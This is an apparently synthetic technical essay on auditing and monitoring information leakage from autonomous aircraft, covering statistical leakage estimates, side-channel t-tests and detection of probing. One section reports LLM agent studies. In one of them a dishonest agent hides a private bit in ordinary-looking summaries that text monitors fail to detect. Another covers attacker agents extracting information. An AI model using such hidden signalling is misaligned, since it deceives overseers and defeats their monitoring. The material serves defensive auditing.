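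Giving each aircraft separate keys is a more certain gain, since a key recovered from one wreck then can't decrypt anything on the others. Operators can also revoke a captured aircraft's credentials, which cuts it off from future updates and keys. But aircraft under radio silence won't receive the revocation until they return, and revocation can't take back weights that the captor has already copied.

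## Testing for leakage before and during a mission

An operator can look for many of these leaks before an opponent does by running a leakage audit, in which the operator plays the role of the observer. The methods come mainly from chip testing and computer security. Researchers have tried them on chips, servers, location records and software agents, so applying them to flights requires much extrapolation.

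### An audit step by step

Suppose the secret is which of two equally likely sites, A or B, the aircraft will photograph. An audit could go as follows:

1. The operator writes down the secret, what the observer can see and what it knows beforehand.
2. The operator flies or simulates matched pairs of missions, one to each site. The two flights have the same starting point, software, weather and air traffic, and chance decides which goes first.
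3. For each flight, the operator records only what the observer could see, such as noisy positions and the timing and bearing of transmissions, and files the true site with the record.
4. The operator trains a model on some of the flights to infer the site from the record.
5. The operator tests the model on flights it has not seen. No flight may contribute to both sets, or the model could recognise the flight instead of the site.
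6. The operator shuffles the site labels at random, repeats the training and testing many times, and compares the real accuracy with the shuffled results.

Only a simulator can match two flights exactly. *SPARC* (2026) describes the same test design for chips that haven't been built yet. It simulates pairs of runs that differ only in the secret key and compares them at every clock cycle, which shows whether and when a leak occurs. An aircraft's operator could similarly look for when a leak appears by repeating the audit on the first minute of each flight, then the first two, and so on.

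If the sites are not equally likely, the operator should subtract the accuracy the observer could have achieved by guessing without watching. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) similarly measures leakage between software agents as the accuracy gained over the observer's earlier view. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the gain is 30 percentage points if the two sites are equally likely, but only 10 if the observer already knows that 70 per cent of flights go to A.

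### From accuracy to bits

Suppose the model names the right site on 80 per cent of unseen flights and errs equally often in both directions. Its guesses then carry

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.28 bits

about the site. The observations must carry at least as much, because the model derived its guesses from them. Fano's inequality gives the same minimum for two equally likely sites even if the errors are lopsided.

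With 200 test flights, the 95 per cent interval on the accuracy is about 74 to 86 per cent, corresponding to a minimum leakage of 0.17 to 0.42 bits. The interval assumes independent flights, and ten flights on the same windy afternoon provide less information than ten independent ones.

If 80 per cent were the best accuracy any observer could achieve, the leakage would be at most 0.6 bits. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) considers using the midpoint of the two limits, here 0.44 bits, but warns that this overestimates leakage when the secrets are not equally likely. If 30 per cent of flights go to B and the observations reveal nothing, the best model always guesses A and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The limits are then 0 and 0.28 bits, so the midpoint is 0.14 bits, although the true leakage is zero.

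A model that gives probabilities avoids this problem. The leakage is at least

H(secret) + average of log₂ q,

where H is the secret's entropy and q is the probability that the model gave to the true secret on each unseen flight. If the model always gives its guess a probability of 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time, the result is again 0.28 bits. If it gives its guess 0.99 and is still right only 80 per cent of the time, the result is −0.34 bits, which is a valid minimum but a useless one. Gupta and colleagues' printed formula uses the model's own confidence instead of the true secret, and would give 0.92 bits for the same overconfident model. Their method therefore depends heavily on correcting the model's probabilities first.

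The leakage estimates were checked on simulated data with known leakage. For one type of data, the method that did best overall had an average error of 0.3 per cent of the secret's entropy without noise, but 21 per cent at a noise level of 50 per cent. Correcting the probabilities in a different way reduced the 21 per cent error to 7 per cent.

Counting how often each observation occurs with each secret gives a more direct estimate, but chance inflates it. If the operator sorts 200 flights into 50 kinds of route, an aircraft that leaks nothing will appear to leak about 0.2 bits. *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (2026), which tests whether the length of a quantum computation reveals its secret, subtracts the average estimate from 200 shuffles. It calls this correction a heuristic and also reports the minimum based on unseen data.

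### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

The aircraft may still leak even if the model is right only half the time. With 200 test flights, a measured accuracy of 50 per cent has a confidence interval of about 43 to 57 per cent. If the true accuracy is 57 per cent and the secret stays the same across flights, such as the aircraft's home base, an observer who watched 51 flights and took the majority of the model's guesses would be right about 84 per cent of the time.

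The audit can also miss rare leaks. If one flight in 500 reveals the site completely, 200 flights have a 67 per cent chance of including no such flight. The audit's model may also be worse than the opponent's, like the particle filter that used only a fifth of the evidence in each position fix.

Trying several models makes the operator less likely to miss a leak but more likely to see one where none exists. With ten independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. Gupta and colleagues therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the strongest of ten results to have a probability of at most 0.5 per cent of arising by chance. An audit with 200 shuffles can only just meet this threshold, since the smallest probability it can report is 1 in 201, or just under 0.5 per cent.

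### Black-box estimators

An operator can audit the aircraft as a black box, using only pairs of secrets and observations. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, describe a tool that uses such pairs to estimate the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible observer. The operator can calculate min-entropy leakage directly from this rate. If the secret is one of two equally likely sites and the best observer guesses wrong 20 per cent of the time, the leakage is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits.

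Counting can estimate this risk only for observations that have occurred before, so it fails on a new flight path. A nearest-neighbour rule instead predicts the secret that went with the most similar earlier observation. For continuous observations such as positions, it takes a majority vote among several neighbours, using slowly more of them as the data grows. The error of this version approaches the Bayes risk as examples accumulate, but Cherubin and colleagues point out that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy on a limited sample for every system. F-BLEAU therefore runs more than one estimator and selects whichever converges fastest.

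The table shows how many examples each method needed to come close to the true risk in three simulated systems with 10,000 possible outputs.

| Simulated system | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Several neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 2 secrets, with adjacent outputs made to indicate different ones | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

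If each example were an hour-long flight, 333 examples would take two weeks of continuous flying and 35,016 would take four years. Operators would have to do most of this testing in simulation, which can miss quirks of the real aircraft. They would also have to decide what makes two flights similar. The test most like a flight used real records of people's locations in San Francisco, with noise added. For two of the three kinds of noise, only the version that uses several neighbours converged, after about 20,000 examples.

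### The fixed-versus-random test

Chip laboratories often use a simpler test, which asks whether there is any leak without measuring its size. They record a chip's power consumption or emissions many times while it processes one fixed input, and many times while it processes random inputs. For each moment they calculate

t = (difference between the two averages) / √(variance₁/N₁ + variance₂/N₂),

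where the variances and the numbers of recordings, N₁ and N₂, are those of the two groups. They usually report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) applies the test to a chip that runs neural networks, where emissions of this kind can reveal the weights.

The number of recordings depends on the smallest difference that matters. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, calculate that a difference of 0.04 standard deviations requires 32,487 recordings in total, if the test may miss a real leak 5 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. They chose 0.04 because differences about that small were enough to recover keys from real devices. A difference of 0.001 requires nearly 52 million. The 2016 edition of the international standard they examined specified 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the security level. (ISO/IEC (2024)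 has since issued a new edition.)

The 2016 edition also allowed a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at each moment of a recording. Whitnall and Oswald calculated that a recording of 600 moments then has a better than even chance of showing a leak that isn't there, even though the laboratory must find it twice in the same place. The usual threshold of 4.5 makes false alarms very rare.

According to *Rosita++* (2021), a pass means only that the test found no leak for those fixed inputs and that number of recordings, so it does not prove safety either. Standaert's *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (2017) also warns against treating the test as a simple verdict on whether a device is safe.

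An operator could adapt the test to flights by comparing repeated missions to one site with missions to random sites. By Whitnall and Oswald's formula, about 208 flights would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in position at one chosen moment. Checking every second of a ten-minute flight would require about 500 flights, because the threshold must be raised to allow for 600 tests.

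The basic test compares averages at one moment at a time, so it can miss a secret that the chip has split into random parts. Mahdion and Oswald say in *Efficiently Detecting Masking Flaws in Software Implementations* that the best option for finding flaws in such protection has been a higher-order version of the test, which looks at several moments together.

### Testing channels together

An aircraft can split a secret between channels in the same way. For example, it might pass east or west of a hill and report on odd or even minutes. Each choice alone is equally likely to go either way, but the two together determine the site.

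| Route | Reports | Site |
|---|---|---|
| East | Odd minutes | A |
| East | Even minutes | B |
| West | Odd minutes | B |
| West | Even minutes | A |

The site is the exclusive-or of the two choices. An observer with only a radar sees the aircraft pass east of the hill and still considers A and B equally likely. The route and the radio each leak 0 bits alone, but an observer of both learns the full 1 bit. Separate audits of the two channels would therefore find no leak. A joint audit that used a linear model would also miss it, because no weighted sum of the two observations separates A from B.

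The chain rule accounts for this:

I(site; route, radio) = I(site; route) + I(site; radio | route),

where I is mutual information and the last term is what the radio adds for an observer who already knows the route. In the hill example the terms are 0 and 1. If the operator sets a limit of 0.5 bits and the route leaks 0.3, everything else may add at most 0.2 for an observer who has seen the route.

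The same rule covers several flights. Suppose a secret stays the same across flights, and each flight lets an observer guess it with 80 per cent accuracy. The first flight leaks 0.28 bits, but the second adds only 0.18 because some of its evidence repeats what the first revealed. Adding the flights' separate figures gives 0.56 bits, which is a safe estimate because it is higher than the true total of 0.46. Adding them is safe only if the observations are independent given the secret. In the hill example they are not, because anyone who knows the site and the route can work out the radio schedule.

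An attack tested on unseen flights gives only a minimum for the leakage, so it can show that an aircraft exceeds its leakage limit but not that the aircraft stays within it. To show that, the operator needs a maximum, which can come from the design. If the aircraft may send only one of 16 fixed messages at fixed times, the content of each message can reveal at most 4 bits, whatever the software does.

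### Two lessons from software agents

Two studies from October 2026 tested language models that exchange messages to complete a task. These software agents are very different from aircraft, but two of the lessons are about auditing itself.

Checking the content of messages can miss a leak. In Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, an agent summarised incident reports so that another program could route them. A dishonest version of the agent wrote up to 16 ordinary summaries and sent one that revealed a private bit when its text was put through a public formula. The formula recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60 per cent, against 98.90 for the honest version. Monitors that checked the structure, wording or predictability of the messages did hardly better than chance.

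Pandey and colleagues also prove that an auditor cannot determine how much a sender leaks from message frequencies alone, even if they are known exactly. They give two senders with identical message statistics and task performance, one of which leaks 4 bits and the other 5. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know which secret the sender held when it sent each message. The operator of an aircraft should therefore file the true site with each flight record.

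The way test data is generated can also create an apparent leak. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a private value, which neither run disclosed. At one stage, a classifier using features such as the number of tool calls told the two runs apart 56.6 per cent of the time. It did no better than chance with shuffled labels, so the result looked like a real leak. But the same run in each pair was always generated first, so the classifier may have detected the order instead of the value. The paper therefore does not count the result as leakage.

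Shuffling cannot reveal this kind of mistake, because it breaks the link with the order of the flights as well as the link with the secret. If an operator flew every mission to A in the morning and every mission to B in the afternoon, a model could learn to tell the missions apart by the light. The operator has to randomise the order before flying.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked 3,195 pairs of channels in which neither channel alone disclosed the private value, and confirmed no case in which combining the two disclosed it. Leaks that require combining two channels may therefore be uncommon when nobody has designed them, though an aircraft that deliberately randomises its route and radio could be more prone to them.

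### Monitoring during the flight

An audit estimates how much the average flight leaks, but an operator may also want to know how much a particular flight is leaking. The aircraft can estimate this by running a simulated observer on board, as Wang and colleagues' simulated platform does with its particle filter. The aircraft gives this observer its own positions with added noise, the times of its transmissions and any visible reactions, then tracks the observer's belief about the secret. One simulated observer should receive all the channels, as the hill example shows. If earlier flights had the same secret, the observer should start with the belief it would have formed from them. A low leakage estimate is reassuring only if the real observer resembles the simulated one.

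The aircraft could respond to a high reading by changing its route or delaying a report, but the response can itself leak information. Suppose the simulated observer's belief is 0.7 for site A and 0.1 for each of three others, and the aircraft takes evasive action whenever the belief in its true destination exceeds 0.6. An opponent who has the same belief and knows the rule can conclude that the destination is A if the aircraft evades, and rule A out if it doesn't. The rule leaks 0.88 bits on average, more than the 0.64 bits leaked by the earlier turn at the river that produced this belief.

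A safer rule is to take evasive action whenever the opponent's belief in any site exceeds 0.6, whether or not that site is the right one. The opponent then learns nothing new from the decision to turn. But in three cases out of ten, the aircraft detours to correct a belief that was wrong and therefore useful to the aircraft. Wang and colleagues' controller may have the same weakness as the first rule, because its privacy score depends on the true destination.

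### Signs of probing

Probing may be detectable because the prober has to present something to the aircraft's sensors, whereas passive observation leaves no trace. The probing methods described earlier suggest some patterns to look for.

| Pattern | How it would help a prober | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle repeats the same manoeuvre many times | Averaging the reactions removes noise | A patrol or a delivery round |
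| It tries small variations, then their opposites | Comparing them shows which stimulus reveals more | A driver looking for a way through |
| It moves again only after the aircraft has reacted | Each reaction matches one stimulus | Stop-and-go traffic |
| Part of the scene flickers in a regular code | The code shows up in encrypted video traffic | Warning lights or an illuminated sign |

These signs are inferred from how the methods work, and none of the experiments on those methods tested whether an aircraft could recognise the signs. A careful prober could also space out its stimuli or vary them at random, though this would make the test longer.

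False alarms are likely to be a problem because probes are rare. Suppose one vehicle in a thousand is a probe, and the software flags 90 per cent of probes and 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be probes. The aircraft cannot abandon a mission at every alarm, and if it visibly stops reacting, the prober learns that the probe has been detected. Limiting every reaction to a few standard manoeuvres avoids both problems, but makes the aircraft worse at tracking ordinary targets.

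Tests on software agents give some evidence about the trade-off. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several agents a piece of information that was harmless on its own, then let an attacking agent question them in turn. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents based on one model refused 31 per cent of the questions that would have helped the attacker. When they also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted, they refused 89 per cent. But with this added step, success on legitimate requests fell from 64–76 per cent to 53–62 per cent across the three models tested.

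Agents that pooled their records and let any one of them veto an answer refused 86 to 90 per cent of the harmful questions and succeeded on 66 to 70 per cent of the legitimate requests. Pooling might also help a fleet, because a prober could show each aircraft only one or two stimuli, too few for any single aircraft to notice a pattern. The aircraft could compare records by radio, but this would give an interceptor more transmissions to analyse. Comparing them after landing would be too late for the current mission but might protect the next one.
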